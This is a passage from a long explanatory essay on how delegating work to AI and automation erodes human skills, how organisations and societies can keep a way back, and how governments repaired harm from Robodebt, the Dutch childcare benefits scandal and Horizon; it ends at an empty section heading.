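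These results are clearer evidence of lower effort during the task than of any lost ability. People who let a chatbot write a sentence have less reason to remember it. Kosmyna herself told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, since it can also indicate inefficient thinking or overload. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They add that people who relied on a search engine quoted their essays just as well as those who used no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that delegating more always leads to greater losses. The last session also reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity could explain part of the result.

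Larger experiments give mixed results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people who did arithmetic and reading tasks. After losing access to an AI, people did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. But Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI did better on a later test taken without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts this gain at 0.27 standard deviations among 211 students and reports that most of it remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had the AI explain things but faded for those who had it write for them.

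Fan finds that, across much of the research, people tend to learn when they still do the thinking. No experiment has randomly assigned how much thinking people do, so this remains only a plausible explanation. The closest tests randomise the tool's design. In a trial with about 1,000 secondary school students, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had practised without AI. Those whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers showed no detectable harm. The 17% figure is uncertain, because *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* reports that it is sensitive to how the analysis accounts for students sharing a class.

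### Does the skill come back?

None of these studies measured how long it takes to retrain people who have lost a skill to automation. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but it involved no retraining. Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both colonoscopy studies, said in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

Some researchers are more optimistic, but they haven't measured recovery either. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, argues that lost skill is in principle the easiest harm of this kind to correct, because a hospital can bring back the practice that AI displaced. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) say people can usually reverse dependence on a technology by deliberately changing their behaviour. They take this claim from earlier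 literature. Their own survey asked 119 software practitioners about their experiences but didn't test their skills.

A better reason for optimism is that people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the difference savings:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

If a clerk took 40 hours to learn a procedure and later relearns it in 10, the saving in time is 75%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept that people should also relearn skills lost to AI faster than they first learned them, but object that the delay can itself be the failure. A clerk with a week available can spend ten hours relearning, but a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected may have less than a minute to take over.

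People who never had the skill need the full 40 hours and a teacher to learn it from scratch. Lower effort may be the quickest problem to correct because the person still knows what to do, but no study here has measured how long that takes.

Research on emergency skills gives some idea of how often people need to practise. In a 2019 randomised trial by Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues, *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, 58% of people who practised CPR every month performed it excellently after a year, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% of those who practised once a year. The trial supports frequent short sessions, but it does not show what schedule a radiologist or programmer needs, because only 26 people completed the monthly training and no machine had taken over their work.

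### Practice, drills and planted errors

**Scheduled unaided practice** is Bainbridge's remedy, but the Polish results suggest that it may not be enough. After the doctors began using AI, they did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it, yet found fewer adenomas in those than before. If AI did cause the fall, working unaided about half the time didn't prevent it, possibly because doctors usually don't find out when they miss an adenoma. Practice should therefore include feedback, for example by having doctors look for adenomas in recorded colonoscopies and then check their answers against experts' markings. Using recordings would also let doctors practise without withholding useful help from patients.

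**Simulator drills** let people rehearse failures that would be too dangerous to cause on purpose. But people can learn a drill without learning to handle the same failure in other forms. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as stalls. The pilots responded consistently when an emergency came in the form they knew from training, but their responses were slower and more varied when it came as a surprise. Trainers should therefore vary the timing and details from drill to drill.

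Aviation rules require some of this practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. Since 2019, airlines have had to train pilots to fly departures and arrivals by hand, to fly slowly and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2022 guidance on flightpath management encourages hand flying on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, but airlines don't have to follow it. Three landings mostly exercise the hand skills that Casner and colleagues found intact. To exercise the skills they found weaker, an instructor could switch off the map display and ask the crew where they are.

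**Forming a judgement first** means that people record their own answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Among 199 participants, the three methods taken together reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. People liked the most effective designs least, so an organisation may have to require them. The experiment measured decisions made with AI, so it doesn't show that judging first preserves skill over several years.

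**Planted errors** can help reviewers notice real ones by making errors less rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. Planted errors also let managers measure reviewers' attention, as Bara recommends. However, they can make a good system look unreliable, so managers should also count how often reviewers reject correct outputs. Managers must also remove every planted error before it can do harm.

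**Tests of unaided performance** are necessary because work done with AI can make people look more skilled than they are. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, in a study that *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises. The Decoder reports that six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. A teacher who saw only the homework would have thought they were improving. The result relies on students' own reports of when they started, and on the assumption that users and non-users would otherwise have developed alike.

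Contests that prohibit AI already test whether competitive programmers can work without it, though they don't teach the skill to those who lack it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compared entrants to these contests with 10,419 users of a practice website where nobody enforces limits on AI. Ordinary users who showed signs of relying on AI in practice tended to improve more slowly, but contest entrants who showed those signs did not. This may be because the contests select people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement, although the study can't prove it.

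Designers can also build practice into the assistance. Fan describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised responding to someone with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. Similarly, *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes help that takes account of what the person is learning in tasks where a person and a machine share control, such as high-performance driving.

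### A drill schedule for four payroll clerks

Suppose software works out the monthly wages of 800 employees, and four clerks supervise it. A clerk needs about six minutes to work out a payslip by hand, so the whole payroll would take about 80 hours. If the software fails, the clerks have three eight-hour days before payday, or 96 hours between them, so they can finish on time as long as they average no more than 7.2 minutes per payslip.

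| Drill | How often | Hours a year per clerk | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out five payslips by hand, then compare them with the software's | Weekly, for 46 weeks | 23 | Explain every difference |
| Check 40 payslips, 10 of which contain planted errors | Monthly | 12 | Each clerk finds at least 8, and the team at least 32 of 40 |
| Work out 40 payslips with the software off | Quarterly | 16 | Finish within 4.8 hours, with at most one wrong |

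This adds up to 51 hours a year for each clerk, or 204 for the team. If each clerk works 1,700 hours a year, the drills take 3% of the team's time.

A single monthly test is a rough measure. If all the errors are equally hard to find, a clerk who normally catches 90% of them will still score below 8 about 7% of the time, and a clerk who catches only 60% will pass about 17% of the time. One low score should therefore lead to extra practice and a retest. The team's total is more reliable. Four clerks who each catch 90% will together score below 32 less than 2% of the time, and four who each catch 60% will score 32 or more less than 1% of the time. But one weak clerk can go unnoticed in the total if the other three are good, so the manager needs the individual scores too.

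The clerks take work back from the software if the team finds fewer than 32 planted errors, or if any clerk fails the quarterly drill twice in a row. They then work out a quarter of the payslips by hand, 200 a month, which takes the team 20 hours. They continue until they have met the standard in two consecutive monthly tests and passed another quarterly drill. During this time, a clerk must approve each payment before the software makes it.

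The calculation also shows a staff shortage that practice would not fix. If one clerk is on holiday, the other three have only 72 hours for 80 hours of work. The company could train a fifth person, or plan to pay everyone last month's wages in an emergency and correct the differences later. All the figures in this example are invented, and no study has shown that these thresholds are right, so a real team would have to adjust the thresholds to its own results.

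### When the fallback is another machine

A critic may reply that the 204 hours are a waste. If clerks and software together make fewer mistakes than clerks alone, and a second program can take over when the first one fails, nobody needs to work out a payslip by hand. In a fighter aircraft that no human could hold steady, the backup has to be another computer. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* cites research showing that handing mental work to a tool can be a sensible adaptation, and philosophers who deny that people should be judged only by what they can do unaided. Nobody expects an accountant to show her competence without a calculator.

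This is right for many tasks, but it depends on two things that an organisation should check. One is whether the person and machine together do better than a person who has kept in practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect part of this gain arose because using AI had made the doctors worse at the unaided colonoscopies in the comparison. In their own study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 22.4% without it in the same period and 28.4% before it was introduced. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% wasn't statistically significant after adjustment, so it doesn't show that AI made detection worse. But comparing AI-assisted doctors with out-of-practice ones can make the AI look more useful than it is.

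The value of a second machine as a check also depends on whether it fails at different times from the first. Suppose each of two programs misses 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 0.25% of the time. If they learned from the same data and have the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 5%, in which case the second program would catch nothing the first missed. When the programs disagree, someone or something has to decide which is right. A third program written by another company could settle most disputes about payslips, but a hospital still needs a doctor who can recognise an unusual growth in a patient's bowel.

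## Keeping organisations and societies able to withdraw

A hospital can employ doctors who are able to work without a technology only if medical schools still train them. An organisation's ability to reverse a delegation often depends on people and suppliers it doesn't control. These can disappear even if every organisation could once have reversed its own decision.

Suppose 30 bus companies adopt the same rostering software, and each dismisses its two schedulers. In the first year, any company that regrets this can rehire two of the 60 schedulers. Ten years later, most of the schedulers have retired or changed careers, and perhaps ten would still take the job. That is enough for five companies to go back to making rosters by hand, but a fault in the software might force all 30 to try in the same week.

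By then the change is hard to reverse, though none of the 30 managers decided to make it permanent. The local college has closed its scheduling course because nobody hires the graduates, and the firm that sold the old planning tools has gone out of business. A company that returns to manual rosters has to rebuild payroll and the passengers' app, which take their data straight from the new software. It also loses a saving of $10,000 a year, and may lose its routes to a cheaper rival at the next tender.

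### An accounting firm that dropped its software

In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described what happened when a Finnish firm with almost 1,000 employees stopped using a program its accountants had come to depend on. They gave a fuller account in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

The program kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. A client that buys a machine for €100,000 might spread the cost over ten years in its own books, at €10,000 a year, but deduct €25,000 on its first tax return. Unless someone records the €15,000 difference and follows it from year to year, errors build up and become very hard to trace.

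The firm bought the program in 2008. Accountants typed in the prices and depreciation methods, and the program produced a finished tax report. One accountant recalled that it was so reliable "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One employee's job was to keep up with the tax rules and teach the others, who didn't have to attend outside training.

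Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two vicious circles. In one, an accountant who trusts a program pays less attention to the work, forgets how to do it, and so needs the program more. In the other, the firm gets good results with less effort, so its managers see no reason to insist on training.

In 2015, the managers moved all the firm's accounting to a single new system, which had no equivalent function. They didn't realise how much the accountants relied on the old program, and the accountants couldn't tell them because they didn't know everything it did. One accountant recalled that people had dismissed recording those differences as a "luxury feature". The employee who knew the rules best disliked the decision and soon left. Nobody was recording the differences, and some months later clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match.

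The firm had to bring in consultants from the old program's maker, who corrected the accounts in time to avoid penalties. The accountants studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and worked backwards from old client records they could still open. They also wrote their own instructions, and this time the managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The recovery was expensive, though. One accountant now spent most of her time on fixed assets, and her manager complained that the manual work used up almost the whole profit margin.

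The evidence consists mainly of 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before or after. At least one of them had never done the work without the program, so she was learning it for the first time. The first paper reports that the firm used the program for more than a decade, but the second reports seven years, which fits the dates.

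The firm could recover because other people still had the skill it had lost. The tax agency noticed the errors, the program's maker could correct them, and the chamber of commerce still taught the subject. If the maker had gone bankrupt and every other firm had let the same skill lapse, the accountants would have had old records and a manual, but perhaps nobody who could answer their questions.

### What stays behind after a system is removed

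Removing a system doesn't return an organisation to its earlier state. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title term for anything an AI system leaves behind that still affects decisions, trust or abilities, and distinguishes six kinds.

| Kind of debris | What remains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Staff who can no longer do the work | The Finnish accountants |
| Data | The system's outputs in the records | A bank trains its next program on the old one's risk scores |
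| Procedural | Routines designed around the system | Officials still sort applicants into the categories it used |
| Accountability | Unsettled responsibility | The agency and the supplier blame each other |
| Legitimacy | Distrust | The public doesn't believe that the replacement is fair |
| Equity | Lasting disadvantage | A family is still in debt after a wrongful demand for repayment |

Data debris can be the hardest to notice. Suppose a bank drops a program because it gave people in one district unfairly low credit scores. The scores remain in the customers' files, where they look like any other fact. If the bank trains a new program on those files, it may learn the same error, even though the bank believes it has fixed the problem.

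Frimpong's two main examples are Amazon's recruiting tool and the Dutch tax agency's fraud software, and the second is much better documented. Amazon developed its tool between 2014 and 2017. It gave applicants one to five stars and learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned it, but nobody has published evidence of how it affected later hiring, and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect is an inference. In the Dutch case, a parliamentary inquiry found that the tax agency had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, more than a year after the agency stopped using the software.

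He proposes a checklist for an organisation retiring a system: preserve a record of the decisions the system influenced, review what went wrong, correct the effects, give people a way to contest decisions, and name someone who remains responsible afterwards. He expects few organisations to do this voluntarily, since it means looking for their own mistakes, and suggests that regulators or public purchasers require it. Preparation makes the work easier. For example, a bank can find and remove every machine-made score if it has labelled them from the start. Without labels, it may be unable to tell them from its employees' judgements.

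### The enrichment paradox

In the model of skill loss by Park and colleagues, a whole society can become stuck in this way. Human capability, H, grows with practice and shrinks as people delegate a larger share, D, of their work. A second equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the machine's capability, and D̄ is the average share that everyone else delegates. The first term is the incentive to delegate to a machine that does the work better, and the second is social pressure. γ and δ set the strengths of these two terms.

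Suppose a company has cut its delegation to 10% of its work while others delegate 90% of theirs. The machine's capability is 0.9 and the company's own is 0.1. With γ and δ both at 0.5, the paper's usual setting, the first term is 0.036 and the second is 0.0405, so the company's delegation grows more than twice as fast as it would if nobody else delegated.

The "paradox" is that a better machine can leave people worse off if it fails. In the simulations, average human capability stays above 0.80 as long as machine capability is below 0.80. Human capability settles at 0.594 when machine capability reaches 0.85, at 0.162 when it reaches 0.90, and at 0.045 when it reaches 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, where human capability falls most steeply.

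They also calculate that recovery time rises from 28.0 to 77.8 units as ε, the capacity to relearn a lost skill, falls from 0.25 to 0.01. They take 0.25 to represent what an individual still remembers, and 0.01 to represent what remains after an institution has lost its knowledge. Their equation for skill gives almost the same times, 27.9 and 77.7, if people start with a capability of 0.01, stop delegating completely, learn at a rate of 0.05 and count as recovered when they reach one half.

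These figures don't fit the paper's warning that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation. The paper doesn't tie its time units to the calendar, but 77.8 units is about 18 months if a unit is a week, and about six and a half years if it is a month. Recovery is also faster than decline at the paper's usual forgetting rate of 0.03, where a society that delegates everything takes about 130 units to fall from one half to 0.01.

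The recovery times assume that everyone stops delegating at the same time and doesn't resume. A company that withdraws alone has to resist the temptation to use a better machine while its rivals keep using it.

Much of the model rests on assumptions.

| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Forgetting rates | Data, but only one estimated decline each for students, doctors, drivers and pilots |
| Learning rate | Set at 0.05 in the simulations, although a fit to school mathematics scores in 15 countries gave 0.013 |
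| What people can relearn from almost nothing (ε) | Assumption |
| Pull of the machine and of other people (γ and δ) | Assumption |
| Threshold of about 0.85 | Result of the simulations, which moves between about 0.82 and 0.92 as the settings change |
| Recovery times | Calculated from the equation, not observed |

The doctors' forgetting rate is uncertain because it comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, and the later Norwegian trial found no such decline. The learning rate matters just as much, because at 0.013 the longest recovery would take about 300 units instead of 77.8. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. The model shows how other people's choices can trap an organisation, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen or how long it will take to get out.

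### Losing influence without a failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from skills to power, arguing that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI ever disobeyed anyone and no single decision was a disaster.

People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so both have to take some account of what people want. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour. People have never had to do without the influence that comes from being needed, so it is easy to overlook.

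If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Workers who are replaced have less money to spend, and a strike no longer costs an employer much. The government comes to rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages, so it has less reason to care what citizens think. Companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement. Each step makes the next harder to resist, because people lose the means to resist it.

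The process can begin before the machine is good enough to take over. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years has little reason to spend those years becoming a radiologist, and a hospital has little reason to pay for her training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage of radiologists then gives the hospital a reason to buy the software.

People might not notice the loss, because they could be getting richer. In the milder version, they live well on investments or government payments but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI systems outcompete them for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

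Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so a trend can slow, split or reverse. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that people may notice the trend and still fail to coordinate, because AI-funded companies would be influencing the governments and media that people would need to use.

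Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. That depends on what people can still do by the time they resist. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count handing over authority as permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way of getting it back. A country that can still replace its systems, and whose voters can still change the law, hasn't reached that point, however much it delegates.

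### Ellul's claim, and some reversals

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued more broadly in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible. He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including ways of running an office as well as machines. He reasoned that once people know a more efficient method, anyone who prefers the old one has to justify it, and that each new method causes problems that people solve with further methods.

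Yet people have reversed some delegations. In 1998 the US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars, since satellites could give a ship's position more easily and accurately. In 2015 it brought the subject back, because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite system. The US Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching it, because its students needed it to pass their licensing exam, so the Navy had textbooks and working instructors to learn from.

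The Navy restored a fallback while continuing to use satellite navigation. That is enough to make a dependence remediable, but it hardly refutes Ellul. The Netherlands went further and gave up its voting machines. Most Dutch voters were using the machines in 2006, when campaigners showed on television that someone could tamper with them. Two years later the government decided to return to paper ballots and red pencils. This was fairly easy because marking and counting ballots takes little skill, and a country doesn't lose business to its rivals by counting votes more slowly.

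The two cases suggest that withdrawal is possible when the organisation can tolerate being less efficient and either someone still has the old skill or anyone can learn it quickly. Ellul's argument and that of Kulveit and colleagues apply better to businesses such as bus companies, which have to win customers, than to a navy or an electoral authority.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

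If they are right about the pace, organisations have time to prepare a way back before they need one. But slow change can also make withdrawal slow. A hospital that spent ten years reorganising itself around a program can't undo that in a month. A slow pace also doesn't resolve the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is itself gradual. Resilience is a better answer because it preserves the ways back that Sienicki and Sienicki consider decisive.

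### Paying for a way out

An organisation can take five measures to keep its own way out open.

| Measure | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Smaller discounts, and the work of connecting two systems | Both suppliers use the same AI model underneath |
| Portable data, in a format that other software can read | Regular exports and test imports | The export leaves out corrections or the reasons for decisions |
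| Written procedures for doing the work by hand | Staff time to keep them current | Nobody has tried to follow them |
| A staffed fallback | Wages and practice time | The only expert leaves |
| Rehearsed withdrawal | Slower work during the rehearsal | The organisation rehearses only when it isn't busy |

The Finnish firm partly had two of these. It could still open its old records, and it had appointed an expert, but only one, and she left when the firm needed her most. It also never rehearsed the change. If its accountants had prepared one set of tax reports in both systems while the old one was still running, they would have seen the results differ and found the missing function before any client did.

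A rehearsal can reveal what an organisation has forgotten, but an annual one is unlikely to keep people in practice. In Park and colleagues' simulations with a machine at 0.90, people required to do a fifth of their tasks without AI kept a capability of 0.305, compared with 0.159 for people with no such requirement. Park and colleagues present this as a 92% improvement, but it is less than a third of full capability. People had to do 40% of their tasks without AI to keep slightly more than half.

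Costs add up quickly for a small organisation. Suppose a bus company moves its two schedulers to other jobs but has each spend 18 days a year making rosters by hand. At $250 a day, this practice costs 2 × 18 × $250 = $9,000 a year. The software saves $10,000 a year, so the company has only $1,000 of that left for the other four measures.

If the 30 companies share ten schedulers instead, the practice costs $45,000 a year, or $1,500 per company. Ten schedulers can help five companies at once, which is enough if one company has a local fault, but not if the supplier goes bankrupt and all 30 lose the software on the same day. If ten of the companies used a different supplier, only 20 would lose their software in that bankruptcy, and they could switch to the other supplier's product.

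A company that spends even $1,500 on a fallback can lose a tender to rivals that spend nothing. The city that awards the routes can remove this disadvantage by requiring every bidder to have a fallback. The EU does something similar in finance. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have tested plans for leaving the suppliers of their most important technology services. Passengers and customers pay for such rules through slightly higher prices, so the rules make more sense for buses and banks than for an app that recommends restaurants.

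### A replacement that was ready in time

Encryption shows what a society can gain by preparing a substitute early. Almost every bank, hospital and government relies on a few mathematical methods to keep its messages and payments secret. They have built other systems on top of these methods, and no organisation could go back to using sealed envelopes instead.

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of these methods while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they were always there. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

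A replacement already existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had asked cryptographers for new methods in 2016, because it expected future quantum computers to break the old ones, and had published the first finished standards in August 2024. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the new standards don't share the weaknesses because they use different mathematics. If NIST had started in 2026 and taken as long, the standards would not have been ready until 2034.

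Replacement encryption exists, but to adopt it each organisation has to find every device and program that contains the old encryption, and some of those are very old. On December 2, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and three other companies also signed, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to follow the new standards sooner. Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) reports that they are also restricting access to cryptographic research.

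NIST has also prepared for the possibility that the replacement fails. In March 2025 it chose a backup for the main new standard for exchanging keys, based on different mathematics. But a new standard can't protect messages that someone has already copied under the old encryption. If a thief copied a hospital's encrypted files last year and later learns how to break that encryption, he can read them no matter how quickly the hospital switches.

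## Repairing the harm done to people by automated decisions

When an automated decision has hurt someone, correcting the record repairs only part of the harm. Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly calculates that a mother owes $6,000, and the agency takes the money out of her benefits. She falls behind with the rent, loses her flat and moves to another town. Her son has to change schools in the middle of his exams and fails them. Two years later an official cancels the debt, but this does not give her back the flat or undo her son's failed exams.

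Repairing this takes four remedies, and an agency can provide any one of them without the others.

| Remedy | What the agency does | What this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the decision | Cancels the debt | The money it has already taken |
| Restoring what it took | Refunds the $6,000 with interest | The lost flat and the failed exams |
| Compensating for what nobody can restore | Pays for the move, the distress and a tutor | Other people with the same false debt |
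| Correcting the system for everyone else affected | Finds those people and stops the error from recurring | Any harm that money can't offset |

### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Horizon

The Australian, Dutch and British governments have each had to attempt all four remedies after scandals that led to official inquiries. The main figures below come from the court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026); the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026); and the British government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

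| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Horizon, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated task | Estimating people's income and raising debts | Picking out suspicious benefit applications | Keeping the accounts of post office branches |
| People harmed | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | 43,753 recognised parents, and their families | Over 13,300 people paid so far |
| From first use to official acceptance of the error | 2015 to 2019 | 2013 to 2019 | 1999 to 2019 |
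| Repaid | Refunds, A$112 million in 2022, and A$475 million more approved in June 2026 | About €40,400 per parent on average, before additional damages | About £1,666 million by July 31, 2026 |
| Beyond repair | Deaths by suicide | Years that children spent away from their parents | Prison terms, and deaths before any payment |

Robodebt took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency. Suppose a woman has no income for half the year and claims benefits, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the other half. Spread over 26 fortnights, this comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while claiming. If people couldn't explain the difference, the agency decided they owed it money, which it could take from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank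 accounts. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, the social services department's lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the agency to use people's actual fortnightly income. A tribunal later rejected averaging in many cases. According to the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, it was apparent by the start of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but the government continued it until November 2019.

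The agency has since refunded or cancelled the debts, but compensation for the other harm is slower and more limited. People from whom it collected money they didn't owe can take A$1,750 without evidence. Most others can take A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which pays up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. People who became mentally ill after a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them can also claim. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of the individual payments, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Beach approved the settlement as fair, but called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing" and wrote that no amount of money could be adequate.

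In the Netherlands, officials did most of the damage after software had labelled an application suspicious. They could stop a family's benefit without looking at its circumstances, or reject a claim over the slightest irregularity, and then demand back large sums. The government now pays at least €30,000 to every parent it recognises as a victim. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch parliament, puts the cost of the repair operation at about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Only about €1.7 billion of this was the basic compensation. The operation also pays off debts, supports families and compensates for additional damage. The government had no figure when members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives.

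More than 2,000 children from these families went into care, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). The government plans to apologise to them in January 2027 and has begun to review a limited number of their files. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from a foster family. Returning children to their parents doesn't restore the years they spent apart.

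The Post Office's Horizon software did the accounts for subpostmasters, who run local post offices under contract and had to make up any shortfall. Faults in the software made it report shortfalls that didn't exist. Some subpostmasters used their savings to cover the reported shortfalls, and others went bankrupt or were imprisoned. The website Why Media reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions between 1999 and 2015, many of which the Post Office brought itself. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs had caused false shortfalls. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

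### Why repair took so long

In all three cases, the person harmed had to prove that the system was wrong. An Australian had to find payslips several years old, although her employer and the agency were better placed to get them. A subpostmaster had to explain a shortfall using records Horizon produced.

People can face the same burden again when they claim compensation. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, explains that Dutch parents who want an individual calculation of their losses have to make a plausible case that the benefits scandal caused those losses. A father who lost his business in 2014 may have thrown away its accounts, or lost them when he lost his house.

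Officials also presumed that the system was right, so each complaint looked like evidence against the person who made it. On that presumption, a subpostmaster whose branch was short of money must have stolen it or made a mistake. Officials who depended on the software for their information had little chance of seeing its errors.

The third cause was that organisations handled complaints one at a time. Many subpostmasters have testified that the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. In Australia, the tribunal could cancel the debt it was reviewing, but the agency kept averaging other people's incomes. In 2017, the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families, two years before the government accepted that the problem was much wider.

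Repair has been slow for the same reason. The Dutch finance ministry estimated that the committee originally responsible for additional damage would have needed at least another 10 to 20 years. The government now steers parents towards two other routes. They can enter their losses on a website and receive an offer in about a month, or tell their story to a foundation, which takes three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four out of five choose the foundation, which closes about 300 cases a month and needs to close at least 675. Many parents seem to want someone to listen to them as well as pay them, which a faster form doesn't provide. The government had aimed to finish the financial repair by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it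 will probably miss this target.

Assessing claims faster means making more mistakes. A quick first check missed 14,805 Dutch parents whom a full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of everyone recognised. Mistakes can also favour the claimant. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which drew on seven sources and internal documents. The ministry rejects the figure of 20,000 because its postal records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. Settling the matter would require repeating every assessment, which the state secretary refuses to do because she doesn't want to put parents through more uncertainty.

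If NRC is right, the mistake cost at least €600 million, counting only minimum payments. The state can bear that loss more easily than a family can bear another wrongful demand. Britain made a similar choice in May 2024. The courts had overturned only about 100 Horizon convictions one by one, so Parliament quashed hundreds more at once and accepted that this might clear a few guilty people.

### What the law offers

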